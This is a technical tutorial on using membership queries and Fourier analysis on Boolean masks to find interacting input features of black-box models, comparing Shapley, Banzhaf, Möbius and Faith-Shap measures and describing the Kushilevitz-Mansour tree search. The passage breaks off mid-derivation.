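# Finding the dominant input interactions of a black-box model with membership queries

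## What an input interaction is, and what a query can reveal

A black-box model is one that people can run but cannot, or do not, inspect internally. Many methods for explaining such models run them on altered versions of an input and infer from the outputs which parts matter. Finding which combinations of parts matter, such as two words that change the output only when both are present, is harder. Researchers in computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data, have worked on a closely related problem since the late 1980s. They call running a function on an input of one's choice a membership query, and their main tool for this problem is Fourier analysis on strings of bits.

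Take a model that scores the sentiment of film reviews. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Each word is a feature, meaning one unit of the input that the asker can keep, hide or change. Suppose the asker leaves the other words in place, hides or keeps "never" and "fails", and reads off these scores:

| "never" | "fails" | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | Score |
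|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| kept | hidden | +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| hidden | kept | −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| kept | kept | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Either word alone lowers the score by 2, but both together give a score of +2, not the −4 that adding their effects would give. This is an interaction, an effect of a set of features that is not the sum of the effects of its smaller subsets.

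The Shapley value, from game theory, is a popular way to divide credit among features. To compute it, one adds the features one at a time, records how much the output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. If "never" comes first, it contributes −2, and "fails" then contributes +4 by raising the score from −2 to +2. In the other order, the contributions swap. Each word therefore has a Shapley value of (−2 + 4)/2 = +1. This divides the total gain of 2 fairly, but it doesn't show that each word lowers the score on its own. In Kang and colleagues' sentiment model, methods that score features individually likewise credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment and miss the interaction between them.

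### The Fourier expansion

A mask specifies which features to keep and which to hide. We write a mask over n features as a point x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is +1 if feature i is kept and −1 if it is hidden, so there are 2ⁿ masks. For a set S of features, the parity function χ_S(x) is the product of the xᵢ for i in S. It equals +1 when S contains an even number of hidden features and −1 when that number is odd. For the empty set, it is the constant 1.

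Parity functions behave like perpendicular axes. In the product of χ_S and χ_T, every feature that lies in both sets cancels, because xᵢ² = 1, and what is left is the parity function of the features that lie in exactly one of the two. Averaged over all masks with equal weight, the parity function of any non-empty set is 0. So the product of χ_S and χ_T averages to 1 if S = T and to 0 otherwise. There are 2ⁿ parity functions, as many as there are masks, so they form a basis. It follows, as Rothvoss sets out in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2025), that every real-valued function on masks has exactly one expansion

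f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), summed over all sets S, where f̂(S) is the average of f(x) χ_S(x) over all masks.

The number f̂(S), read "f-hat of S", is the Fourier coefficient of S. For the sentiment model the four averages give

f(x) = −0.5 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.5x₁x₂.

The pair's coefficient of 1.5 is three times the next largest. The single-word coefficients are still positive because they too average over the presence and absence of the other word. Only the pair's coefficient shows that the words interact, and the Shapley value doesn't use it. In the appendix to *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues derive that the Shapley value of a feature is twice the sum of f̂(S)/|S| over the sets S that contain the feature and have an odd number of members. Interactions between two or four features therefore don't contribute to any Shapley value.

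Squaring the expansion and averaging over masks removes all the cross terms and leaves Parseval's identity:

average of f(x)² = Σ f̂(S)².

The left-hand side, which we call M, is the mean square of the function. In the sentiment example, M is (0 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3, and the squared coefficients 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25 also sum to 3. A classifier that outputs only +1 or −1 always has M = 1.

The degree of an interaction is the number of features in its set, and a function is low-degree if it has no large coefficients on big sets. A function is sparse if all but a few of its 2ⁿ coefficients are close to zero. If a classifier is stable, meaning that hiding or restoring each feature with a small probability γ rarely changes its label, then large sets contribute little to the sum of its squared coefficients. Rubinfeld and Lou (2026), in *Randomness and Computation, Lecture 17*, bound the share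 from sets of 1/γ or more features by 2.32 times the probability that the label changes.

Whether language models are sparse in this sense is an empirical question. Kang and colleagues fitted a surrogate, a simpler function that stands in for the model, to the sentiment scores of film reviews. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, the surrogate had about 370 non-zero coefficients and reproduced nearly all the variance of the model's output over random masks. For reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, it had only about 82 on average, although there are at least 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets, and it reproduced 71 percent of the variance. The remaining 29 percent could lie in many small coefficients that the search missed, so the model is probably less sparse on long reviews than the surrogate's 82 coefficients suggest.

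### How many coefficients can be heavy

Choose a threshold θ and call a coefficient heavy if its absolute value is at least θ. Suppose N coefficients are heavy. Their squares add up to at least Nθ², and by Parseval's identity all the squares together add up to M. Hence

N ≤ M/θ².

Rubinfeld and Lou prove this for classifiers, where the bound is 1/θ². *Learning DNF through Generalized Fourier Representations* (2025) traces the lemma to a 1993 paper by Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour and assumes only that the function's mean square is at most 1. The same argument works for any real-valued model once M replaces the 1. The bound does not depend on the number of features, so it is the same for a model with ten features and a model with a thousand if their mean squares are equal.

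When outputs are real-valued, the bound depends on their scale and on any constant offset. Multiplying every output by 10 multiplies M by 100, so a threshold is meaningful only relative to the scale of the output. If a model's scores average 50, M is at least 2,500 even if no feature has any effect. Subtracting the average output first removes the coefficient of the empty set and replaces M with the variance, which gives a tighter bound on the number of coefficients that involve features.

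A small function will serve as the running example in what follows:

g(x) = 0.8 x₁x₃ + 0.3 x₂ + 0.1 x₄.

The function g has four features and therefore 16 coefficients, of which three are nonzero: 0.8 on {1,3}, 0.3 on {2} and 0.1 on {4}. Its degree is 2, and its mean square is 0.64 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.74. At a threshold of 0.5, the bound allows at most two heavy coefficients (0.74/0.25 = 2.96), and g has one. At 0.25, it allows at most eleven, and g has two. This narrows things little when there are only 16 sets, but if we add 996 features that g ignores, the bound stays at eleven while the number of sets grows to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Shapley values, which score single features, again miss the interaction between features 1 and 3. Both features get exactly 0, though their interaction accounts for 86 percent of the variance.

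### Queries, random examples and the hidden parity

In learning theory, the learner usually receives random examples, which are pairs of a randomly chosen input x and its output f(x). With a membership query, the learner chooses x and receives f(x). Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that the name comes from functions with outputs 0 and 1, where the answer shows whether x is a member of the set on which the function equals 1. The name is also used for real-valued models, although the answer is then a number and no longer indicates membership. Anyone who can run a model on inputs of their choice can make membership queries, which give stronger access than random examples do.

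Suppose f is the parity function of an unknown set S of k features, so that its coefficient for S is 1 and all the others are 0. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, measure how well a set K of features explains a classifier by drawing two inputs that agree on K and are otherwise random, and asking how often the classifier gives them different labels. They prove that, when the features are independent, this error rate is ½(1 − W), where W is the sum of the squared coefficients of K and all its subsets. For f, W is 1 if K contains all of S and 0 otherwise, so knowing k − 1 of the k features is no better than knowing none.

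This is a serious problem for greedy selection, which starts from the empty set and repeatedly adds the feature that improves the explanation most. No addition improves the explanation until the last member of S is added, so the procedure has no basis for choosing the earlier ones. On hidden parities of two or more features, Koriche and Bounia's greedy baseline found the best set in 7 of 120 runs, while their own method, which looks for large Fourier coefficients, found it in all 130 of its runs. Both methods could run the classifier on inputs of their choosing, so the greedy baseline's failures come from the score it uses to select features.

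Greedy selection does worse when there are distractors, and g has two, features 2 and 4. It picks feature 2 first, which explains 12 percent of the variance, and then feature 4. Together they explain 14 percent, while {1,3} explains 86 percent. Adding just feature 1 or just feature 3 to the pair doesn't increase the explained variance.

Koriche and Bounia chose these targets to defeat greedy selection, so the targets don't show how often trained models contain anything like a pure parity. On small neural networks trained on nine tabular datasets, with 8 to 20 columns each, the greedy baseline reached the optimum in 211 of 270 runs, against 246 for the Fourier method, and its largest gap from the optimum was 0.018 in error rate. Greedy selection is mostly good enough for models of that size, but it gives no warning when it fails.

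Random examples are enough to find a hidden parity as long as every label is correct. If 1 marks a hidden feature and 0 a kept one, each example becomes a linear equation, modulo 2, in n unknowns, one for whether each feature belongs to S. Gaussian elimination solves the system, but it fails once some labels are wrong, because it adds equations together and the errors accumulate. The best algorithm that Servedio reports for noisy parities, published by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman in 2003, takes time 2^O(n/log n). *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) explains that the algorithm looks for small groups of examples whose inputs add up to a vector with a single 1 in it. The labels in each group then add up to a guess about one feature, and a majority vote over many such groups outweighs the noise. Finding small enough groups takes a very large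 number of examples. In April 2026 *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* still described the general problem as widely conjectured to be hard, though sparse parities, with few features in S, are more tractable.

Queries make the noisy problem easy. A learner can run the function on a random input, then on the same input with only feature i changed. Without noise, the two labels differ exactly when i is in S. If 5 percent of labels are wrong, independently of each other, the comparison is right about 90 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), and repeating it from a few dozen random inputs is enough to tell whether i is in S. The number of queries needed to test all n features grows only slightly faster than n. This method doesn't work with random examples alone, because two random inputs with many features almost never differ in exactly one.

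The same gap appears for k-juntas, which are functions that depend in any way on only k of their n features. Servedio describes a query method based on binary search. It starts with two inputs that have different outputs, changes half of the differing features in one to match the other, and repeats the process with the new input and whichever of the two has a different output from it. About log₂ n steps isolate one feature that matters, and learning the whole function takes time polynomial in n and 2ᵏ. The fastest known algorithm that uses only uniformly random examples takes time of about n^(0.6k), which is on the order of 10¹⁸ steps for a thousand features and k = 10.

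Neither trick carries over directly to a large trained model. Almost every feature shifts the model's real-valued output a little, so a search for features that have any effect would return nearly all of them. Comparisons that change one feature at a time can also mislead when several parities are mixed. Rubinfeld and Lou give the example of a function that outputs +1 if x₁ = +1 and the product of all the features if x₁ = −1. Starting from the input with every feature kept, changing any feature other than the first has no effect, so someone who tested only around that input would conclude that feature 1 alone matters. But the function's Fourier expansion has coefficients of size ½ on four sets: the empty set, {1}, the set of all features, and the set of all features except the first.

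Heavy coefficients are therefore a more useful target than relevant features. For any one set S, averaging f(x) χ_S(x) over random examples is enough to estimate f̂(S). For a classifier, about (1/γ²) log(1/δ) examples give an estimate within γ with probability at least 1 − δ. The difficulty is knowing which sets to check. A thousand features have 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and more than 8 trillion sets of five, and a search that stops at any fixed size would miss larger interactions.

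Rubinfeld and Peng (2026), in *Randomness and Computation, Lecture 18*, define the task as producing, given query access to f and a threshold θ, a list that contains every set whose coefficient has magnitude at least θ and no set whose coefficient has magnitude below θ/2. The gap between θ/2 and θ is needed because estimates from finitely many queries cannot separate a coefficient just above the threshold from one just below it. Checking all 2ⁿ sets would work but is infeasible beyond a few dozen features. Rubinfeld and Peng note that no efficient method is known from uniform random examples alone. With queries, the number of steps can be polynomial in n and 1/θ.

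## Setting up the function to be queried and the measure of interaction

Every number in the "never fails" table depends on choices made before running the model. The features were words, each hidden word was replaced with a stand-in, the output was a sentiment score, and the explanation concerned one sentence. These choices define the value function, which maps each mask to the model's output on the input masked that way. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain and how they summarise each feature's influence. Changing any of these choices can change which interactions a search finds, even though the model stays the same.

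### Choosing the features

In their *SPEX* experiments, Kang and colleagues used words as features for film reviews, sentences for questions about Wikipedia articles, and the 48 cells of a grid for a photograph. Larger units mean fewer features and fewer queries, but an interaction inside a unit is then counted as part of that unit's own effect. If "never fails" counts as one feature, only two rows of the table remain, with a score of 0 when the phrase is hidden and +2 when it is kept. The expansion is then 1 + x, which doesn't show that each word lowers the score by itself.

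Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, score whole sentences first and then split a few into phrases or words. This saves queries, as long as the first pass keeps every sentence that matters in combination with another. A first pass based on Shapley values would discard features 1 and 3 of the running example g, because both have a Shapley value of 0.

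### Replacing what is hidden

A model needs a complete input, so hiding a feature means replacing it with something else. The method that takes the fewest model runs is a fixed baseline, which uses the same replacement every time and needs one run per mask. Common baselines are a token for an unknown word, a blur over part of an image, or the mean of a table column. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) cautions that tabular data rarely offer a neutral reference value, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change an explanation.

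Suppose a model multiplies two columns, u and w, and we want to explain its output at u = 3 and w = 2. If hidden values are replaced by a baseline of 0, the output is 6 when both values are kept and 0 otherwise, so the whole output comes from the interaction. With a baseline of 1, the outputs are 1 (both hidden), 3 (only u kept), 2 (only w kept) and 6 (both kept), so the interaction is 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows that the interaction from a product term is generally proportional to the product of the two features' distances from their baselines. A feature that already equals its baseline, such as a black image patch under a black mask, can't take part in any interaction.

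The baseline also sets the scale of the value function. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) tested three baselines on small molecules whose exact values over all masks were available. The standard deviation of the value function was about 0.2 when the baseline was the average atom's features, and about 6.5 when every hidden value was set to 1. By Parseval's identity, no coefficient of a non-empty set can exceed the standard deviation in magnitude. A search with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore find nothing for a molecule with a standard deviation of 0.2.

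The alternative is to sample replacements from data and average the outputs, which takes several runs per mask. Marginal replacement draws the hidden features independently of the kept ones, so it can produce implausible combinations when features are correlated. Conditional replacement draws only values that fit the kept features, but it also credits each feature with what it reveals about the others. Suppose a model adds u and w, which are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. For u = w = 1, marginal replacement gives average outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 2 when we keep neither feature, only u, only w, and both, so there is no interaction. Conditional replacement gives 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 2, an interaction of −1. This interaction comes from the data, since the model only adds, so conditional replacement is the wrong choice for finding out what a model computes. Oh (2026), in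 *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, notes that the right choice depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or to the data.

Realistic replacements can also bias the output. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) examines random and conditional word replacements in inputs to the language models BERT and RoBERTa, and finds that a replacement word can interact with the remaining words and push the output in one direction.

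### Choosing the output number

For a classifier, we can measure the output as a probability or as a logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Both scales are valid, but an interaction on one may be absent on the other. For example, suppose the logit is −4 with two words hidden, and revealing each word adds 3. The words don't interact on the logit scale. The probabilities with neither, one and both words visible are about 0.02, 0.27 and 0.88, so the interaction on the probability scale is 0.88 − 0.27 − 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.36.

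When a language model must answer "True" or "False", Kang and colleagues subtract the log-probability of "False" from that of "True". For longer answers they keep the model's original answer fixed and measure how likely the model is to produce it from the masked input. If the answer has ℓ tokens y₁, …, y_ℓ, the value is

(1/ℓ) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, masked input), summed over t from 1 to ℓ.

The average log-probability of the original answer's tokens is the negative of the log-perplexity. It measures only how likely the original answer is, so two masks that lead to opposite answers can have the same value. In a long answer, averaging also reduces the effect of a decisive word. If the log-probability of one token out of 20 falls by 4 and the others don't change, the average falls by only 0.2.

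When a provider returns text without probabilities, the asker can score how similar the new text is to the original answer, for instance with a second model that compares meanings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some of these similarity scores led to explanations close to those from log-probabilities, depending on the model and the task. The explanations they compared scored individual spans of text. Agreement on those doesn't guarantee agreement on interactions, because a similarity score can change the scale nonlinearly, as converting logits to probabilities does.

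### Explaining one prediction or the whole model

The value functions so far are local because they describe what happens when features of one input are removed. A global explanation describes the model over a distribution of inputs. In the simplest global setting, the usual one in learning theory, xᵢ is the actual value of a binary feature, so the asker doesn't need replacement values for removed features. Koriche and Bounia explain classifiers in this setting.

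Fumagalli and colleagues also define global value functions on sets of features. One assigns to each set S the variance of the model's expected output once the features in S are known. When the features are independent, the part of this variance that belongs to S but not to any smaller subset is the variance of the pure effect of S. For fair ±1 features, this equals f̂(S)². The squares measure how much each set matters across inputs, but not the direction of its effect. Another value function uses the model's average loss instead of the variance, so it shows which features help the model predict correctly.

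### Unnatural queries

A long-standing objection to membership queries is that they use inputs that would never occur. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade, 2012) describes Lang and Baum's 1992 experiments on handwritten characters and digits, where the algorithm's queries often looked meaningless to people. People can't label such images reliably. A trained model always returns a number, but that number may reflect how the model reacts to damaged inputs. Uniformly random masks routinely cause such damage. In a text of 1,000 words, nearly every mask hides between 450 and 550 words.

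*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows the effect in a model that classifies brain scans. The model correctly predicted a tumour on the full image. When the researchers blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible, it predicted "healthy". Researchers call this effect missingness bias because the errors lean consistently towards one class.

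How much this harms an interaction search depends on the form of the bias. Suppose that hiding h of 10 features lowers the output by 0.01h², whichever features they are. Expanding the square gives every feature a coefficient of 0.05 and every pair a coefficient of −0.005. All 45 pairs appear to interact slightly, but none stands out, and with more features the effect per pair shrinks. A bias that depends on which features are hidden is more dangerous, because it can concentrate on a few sets and look like a real interaction.

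One remedy is to stay close to real inputs. Awasthi and colleagues call a query r-local if it differs from some random example in at most r features. They prove that such queries are enough to learn sums of a few products of 0/1 features when r is proportional to log n plus the log of the number of products. The proof assumes that changing one feature never changes an input's probability by more than a constant factor. The guarantee weakens for functions that fit no simple class exactly, and a trained network is probably one of these. For such functions, under the uniform distribution, queries that change only a constant number of features don't help. The theorem also assumes a supply of random examples to query around, whereas a local explanation has one natural input.

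Monteiro Paes and colleagues apply the same idea to single inputs by limiting how many units they alter at once. This limit obscures redundancy, because if three sentences each contain the answer and no query hides more than two, the output may never change. Two alternatives to this limit are coarser features, since deleting a whole sentence usually leaves readable text, and sampled replacements, which have the drawbacks described above.

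Developers can also retrain a model on masked inputs or change its architecture so that it handles missing parts. Outsiders can do neither, so Sridhar and colleagues correct the outputs. They replace the logits z with Wz + b, fitting the matrix W and vector b so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the full inputs. On medical images, text and tables, this correction reduced missingness bias and was competitive with methods that require more computation.

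However, a single correction of this kind does little for an interaction search on logits. The Fourier expansion is linear, so W mixes each set's coefficients across classes, and b changes only the coefficient of the empty set. If W is invertible, a set with a spurious coefficient in any class before the correction still has one in at least one class after it. Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias further by fitting a separate correction for each fraction of hidden features. These corrections can remove spurious interactions because they vary with the mask.

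### Measures of interaction

Write v(S) for the value when the features in S are kept and all others are hidden. This is the function f of the previous section, indexed by sets instead of ±1 strings. Let T be a context, meaning a set of other features that are also kept. The interaction of features i and j in the context T is

v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

For a larger set S, one adds up v(T ∪ L) over all subsets L of S, with a minus sign whenever S has an odd number of features that L lacks. For a single feature, this is the change in output when the feature joins T. Several common measures differ only in the contexts they use:

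- The Möbius coefficient m(S), also called the Harsanyi interaction, uses only the empty context, with everything outside S hidden. The Möbius coefficients of S and all its subsets add up to v(S).
- The Banzhaf interaction index is the plain average over all contexts.
- The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average in which every size of context has the same total weight. For a single feature, it is the Shapley value.

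Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from approximation instead. They choose a maximum order ℓ and look for numbers E(T), one for each set T of at most ℓ features, such that v(S) is close to the sum of E(T) over the subsets T of S. The fit must be exact when all features are hidden and when all are kept. For the other masks, it minimises a weighted squared error, where a mask that keeps s of the n features has weight proportional to (n − 1)/(C(n,s) · s · (n − s)) and C(n,s) is the number of sets of size s. They prove that no other index from this family of regressions satisfies the natural extensions of Shapley's axioms. With ℓ = 1 the result is the Shapley value, and with ℓ = n it is the Möbius coefficient.

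The table gives the measures for the "never fails" scores and for a second function, an AND of three features, whose value is 1 if all three are kept and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | "never" or "fails" | Both words | AND: one feature | AND: two | AND: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier coefficient | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Möbius coefficient | −2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1 | 6 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
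| Shapley interaction index | 1 | 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, ℓ = 2 | −2 | 6 | −1/6 | 1/2 | none |

With two words, the pair has only one possible context, so every measure gives 6 except the Fourier coefficient, which is a quarter of that. The measures give different values for the single words because only the Möbius coefficient and Faith-Shap leave out the case in which the other word is present. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) reports Möbius coefficients for a real sentiment model on the full sentence. "Never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative coefficient, and their pair had a strongly positive one. Hiding "never" moved the model's score from +0.98 to −0.96.

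In the AND, no pair affects the output without the third feature, yet three of the measures give each pair 1/2. Faith-Shap also gives each single feature −1/6, although no feature ever lowers the output. With ℓ = 2, it has no term for the triple, so it fits the triple's effect as closely as possible using terms for smaller sets.

This spreading can be useful when the aim is a short summary. Tsai and colleagues consider 11 people who produce nothing unless at least two take part. Each participant then adds 1, and each pair of participants subtracts 0.2 through friction. With ℓ = 2, Faith-Shap gives about 0.95 per person and −0.19 per pair, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the rule. The alternative Shapley–Taylor index, which uses Möbius coefficients below the maximum order, gives 0 for every person and every pair. Each person gets 0 because a lone person produces nothing. Each pair gets 0 because,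 with all 11 present, the total friction of 55 × 0.2 = 11 cancels the 11 that the participants add, leaving nothing to distribute among the pairs.

### Converting between the measures

An asker who knows all the Fourier coefficients can compute any of the other measures without further queries. Kang and colleagues derive the formulas in *SPEX*. With +1 for a kept feature, and with s and t for the sizes of S and T, they are:

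- Möbius: m(S) = 2ˢ Σ (−1)ᵗ⁻ˢ f̂(T), summed over all T that contain S.
- Banzhaf interaction: 2ˢ f̂(S).
- Shapley interaction: 2ˢ Σ f̂(T)/(t − s + 1), summed over all T that contain S and for which t − s is even.

For "never", the first formula gives 2 × (0.5 − 1.5) = −2, as in the table. Conversely, f̂(S) is the sum of m(T)/2ᵗ over all T that contain S.

The Banzhaf index is therefore the Fourier coefficient on a different scale. A search for heavy Fourier coefficients is a search for large Banzhaf interactions, except that larger sets must have larger interactions to be found. At a coefficient threshold of 0.5, a pair must have a Banzhaf interaction of at least 2, and a set of five features must have one of at least 16.

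### Noise

Suppose every answer contains an independent random error with variance σ². The Möbius coefficient of a set of s features adds and subtracts 2ˢ answers, so its error has variance 2ˢσ². For ten features, the typical error is 32 times that of a single answer. The estimate of a Fourier coefficient is an average over N queries, so errors in the answers contribute σ²/N to its variance, whatever the size of the set.

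Part of the difference is scale, since converting a Fourier coefficient to a Banzhaf index multiplies its error by 2ˢ. The rest comes from the number of answers used: a Fourier coefficient uses the answers for all masks, whereas a Möbius coefficient uses only those for masks that hide everything outside S. If the asker has queried all masks of 20 features once, the error in a pair's Banzhaf index is typically 512 times smaller than the error in its Möbius coefficient. In a long text, the masks used to compute a pair's Möbius coefficient are also among the least natural queries, because they leave at most two words visible.

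The Fourier basis also limits the effect of coefficient errors, because by Parseval's identity their squares add up to the function's mean squared error. The Möbius basis isn't orthogonal, so it has no such identity. Kang and colleagues report that the algorithm from *Learning to Understand*, which searches directly for Möbius coefficients, fails in practice because of amplified noise. They recommend finding Fourier coefficients first and then converting them. The conversion is exact for the fitted surrogate, but it magnifies the surrogate's errors, since an error of ε in f̂(T) changes m(S) by 2ˢε for every subset S of T.

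Averages over contexts can also be noisy when there are few samples. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) analyse a standard estimator of the Shapley interaction index that uses the same sampled masks for every set. For sets of k ≥ 2 features, their bound on its variance grows in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹. With n = 100 features, the bound is 100 times larger for triples than for pairs.

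### When one AND becomes many coefficients

The Fourier basis has its own weakness, which is that it spreads an AND across many small coefficients. An AND of k features is the product of the terms (1 + xᵢ)/2, which expands into 2ᵏ Fourier coefficients of size 1/2ᵏ each. For ten features, that is 1,024 coefficients of about 0.001. Rescaling the output so that its mean square is 1 raises them only to about 0.03, so a search at a threshold of 0.1 would find none of them. In the Möbius basis, the same function has a single coefficient of 1. A parity of ten features, by contrast, has one Fourier coefficient but 1,024 nonzero Möbius coefficients, the largest of which is 1,024.

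A long AND has small Fourier coefficients because random masks rarely satisfy it. Only one mask in 1,024 satisfies an AND of ten features, so the AND hardly affects the average output. But the prediction to be explained is for the unmasked input, where all ten features are present. A search for large coefficients can therefore miss a condition that determines this prediction.

The choice of replacement can even turn a parity into an AND. For example, a model might output 1 if an odd number of three fair bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. As a function of its inputs, this model is a constant plus a single parity. To explain one input, the asker samples the hidden bits and averages the outputs, which gives 1/2 unless all three bits are kept. As a function of masks, the model is therefore a constant plus an AND multiplied by 1/2 or −1/2. The AND has eight nonzero Fourier coefficients, while the parity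 has one.

Both bases have some empirical support. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues computed all the Möbius coefficients of three trained models with about 20 features each, or about a million coefficients per model. A few thousand of these were enough to reproduce nearly all of each model's output over the masks.

### Whether one number per set is enough

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that a signed number for each pair of features cannot show how the features work together. People usually read a positive number as synergy, where the features achieve more jointly than separately, and a negative one as redundancy. The proof uses three-bit parity with sampled replacements. Indices that keep the interaction orders separate, such as the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap, give every pair 0, which hides the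 cooperation. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair +1/4 or −1/4, which suggests pairwise effects that don't exist.

Aghilar and colleagues instead propose three numbers per feature, based on how much the feature reduces the model's error in different contexts. Uniqueness is the smallest reduction in any context. Redundancy is the reduction from the feature alone minus the smallest reduction, and synergy is the largest reduction minus the reduction from the feature alone. Each bit of the parity has uniqueness 0, redundancy 0 and synergy 1/2.

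The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. Aghilar and colleagues describe it as an exact failure on one small example, not a universal impossibility. The zeros for Faith-Shap also depend on the maximum order ℓ. With ℓ = 3 every pair gets 0, but with ℓ = 2 the formula of Tsai and colleagues gives 1/4 in absolute value, half the entry for the AND in the table. Most importantly, the failure concerns reports limited to pairs. A method that can return sets of any size could report the triple, whose Möbius coefficient is 1/2 in absolute value.

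Oh gives a simpler example that also affects methods without a size limit. Consider two fair bits and sampled replacements, and compare an OR whose inputs are both 1 with an AND whose inputs are 1 and 0:

| Kept | OR at (1, 1) | AND at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| first only | 1 | 1/2 |
| second only | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1/4 | −1/4 |

The interaction is −1/4 both in the OR, where either input makes the other unnecessary (substitution), and in the AND, where the second input switches off the first (blocking). The pair's interaction value therefore can't be used to distinguish the two mechanisms. When Oh tested whether interaction values alone could separate them, the accuracy was 0. Labels based on a feature's effect alone, its effect in context and the effect of the remaining features identified the mechanisms in about 75 percent of cases.

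The single-feature coefficients resolve the ambiguity in this example. The Möbius coefficients of the two inputs are both +1/4 for the OR, but +1/4 and −1/4 for the AND. Oh likewise found that the labels worked about as well when computed from Shapley interaction values together with the attribution of the remaining features. A complete list of Fourier or Möbius coefficients determines the value function. Someone who keeps only the heaviest set and its sign knows that the features interact, but needs the coefficients of its subsets to tell how they interact.

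## Tree search for large coefficients: the Goldreich-Levin and Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm

The search for heavy coefficients comes from cryptography. A one-way function h is easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers wanted a hard-core bit, which anyone can compute from the secret x but nobody who sees only h(x) can guess much better than by tossing a coin. In 1989 Goldreich and Levin gave a general construction in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*. The construction adds a random string r, which is published with h(x). The bit is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s at the positions where r has a 1, and 0 if the number is even. They proved that nobody can guess this bit well from h(x) and r if h is one-way.

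If we fix x, a program that guesses the bit is a function of r, and the correct answers are the parity of r over the positions where x has a 1. A program that is right 60 percent of the time has a Fourier coefficient of 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 on that set of positions. A fast way to list all sets with coefficients that large would give a short list of candidates for x, and we could find the right one by computing h on each. Anyone who could guess the bit could therefore invert h.

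In 1991 Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour used the same idea to learn decision trees. Their version is a tree search that works for any function the asker can query.

### Splitting the sets into groups

Number the features from 1 to n in any order. For each p, sort all 2ⁿ sets into groups according to which of the first p features they contain. The group of A, where A is a subset of the first p features, holds every set S whose members among those p features are exactly A. Its weight W(A) is the sum of f̂(S)² over the group. At p = 0 a single group holds every set and has weight M, the mean square of f. At p = n each group holds one set. The search runs as follows:

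1. Start with the single group at p = 0.
2. Split every remaining group in two, according to whether a set contains feature p + 1.
3. Estimate the weight of each half and drop it if the estimate is below θ²/2.
4. Increase p by 1 and repeat until p = n, then list the sets that remain.

A group that contains a heavy set weighs at least θ², so the search never removes it if the estimates are accurate. The weights at each level add up to M, so only a few groups can weigh enough to be kept.

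For the running example g(x) = 0.8 x₁x₃ + 0.3 x₂ + 0.1 x₄, a threshold of θ = 0.5 gives a cutoff of 0.125. With exact weights, the search makes eight estimates:

| Split on | Sets in the group | Weight | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| feature 1 | contain 1 | 0.64 | keep |
| feature 1 | lack 1 | 0.10 | drop |
| feature 2 | contain 1 and 2 | 0 | drop |
| feature 2 | contain 1, lack 2 | 0.64 | keep |
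| feature 3 | contain 1 and 3, lack 2 | 0.64 | keep |
| feature 3 | contain 1, lack 2 and 3 | 0 | drop |
| feature 4 | {1,3,4} | 0 | drop |
| feature 4 | {1,3} | 0.64 | keep |

Greedy selection failed on g because feature 1 explains nothing by itself. The tree search succeeds because its first split measures the total weight of all sets that contain feature 1. With four features, the search needs eight estimates, which saves little over computing all 16 coefficients. If we add 996 features that don't affect g, the search needs 2,000 estimates, while the number of sets grows to 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

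Many small coefficients can together give a group enough weight to survive the first few levels of the search. Suppose a function has about a thousand coefficients of 0.03, spread evenly over the groups, with a total weight of 0.9. At θ = 0.5, the search keeps both groups at the first level, where each weighs about 0.45, and all four at the second, where each weighs about 0.22. It drops all eight at the third level, where each weighs about 0.11. The small coefficients therefore require extra estimates but don't add any sets to the list.

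### Estimating a group's weight from pairs of inputs

At the first split each group contains half of all sets, so nobody can add up its squared coefficients one by one. Fortunately, the weight is also an average over inputs. Write an input as (y, z), where y holds the first p features and z holds the other n − p. Multiply f(y, z) by χ_A(y) and average over y while z stays fixed. All sets outside the group average to 0, which leaves

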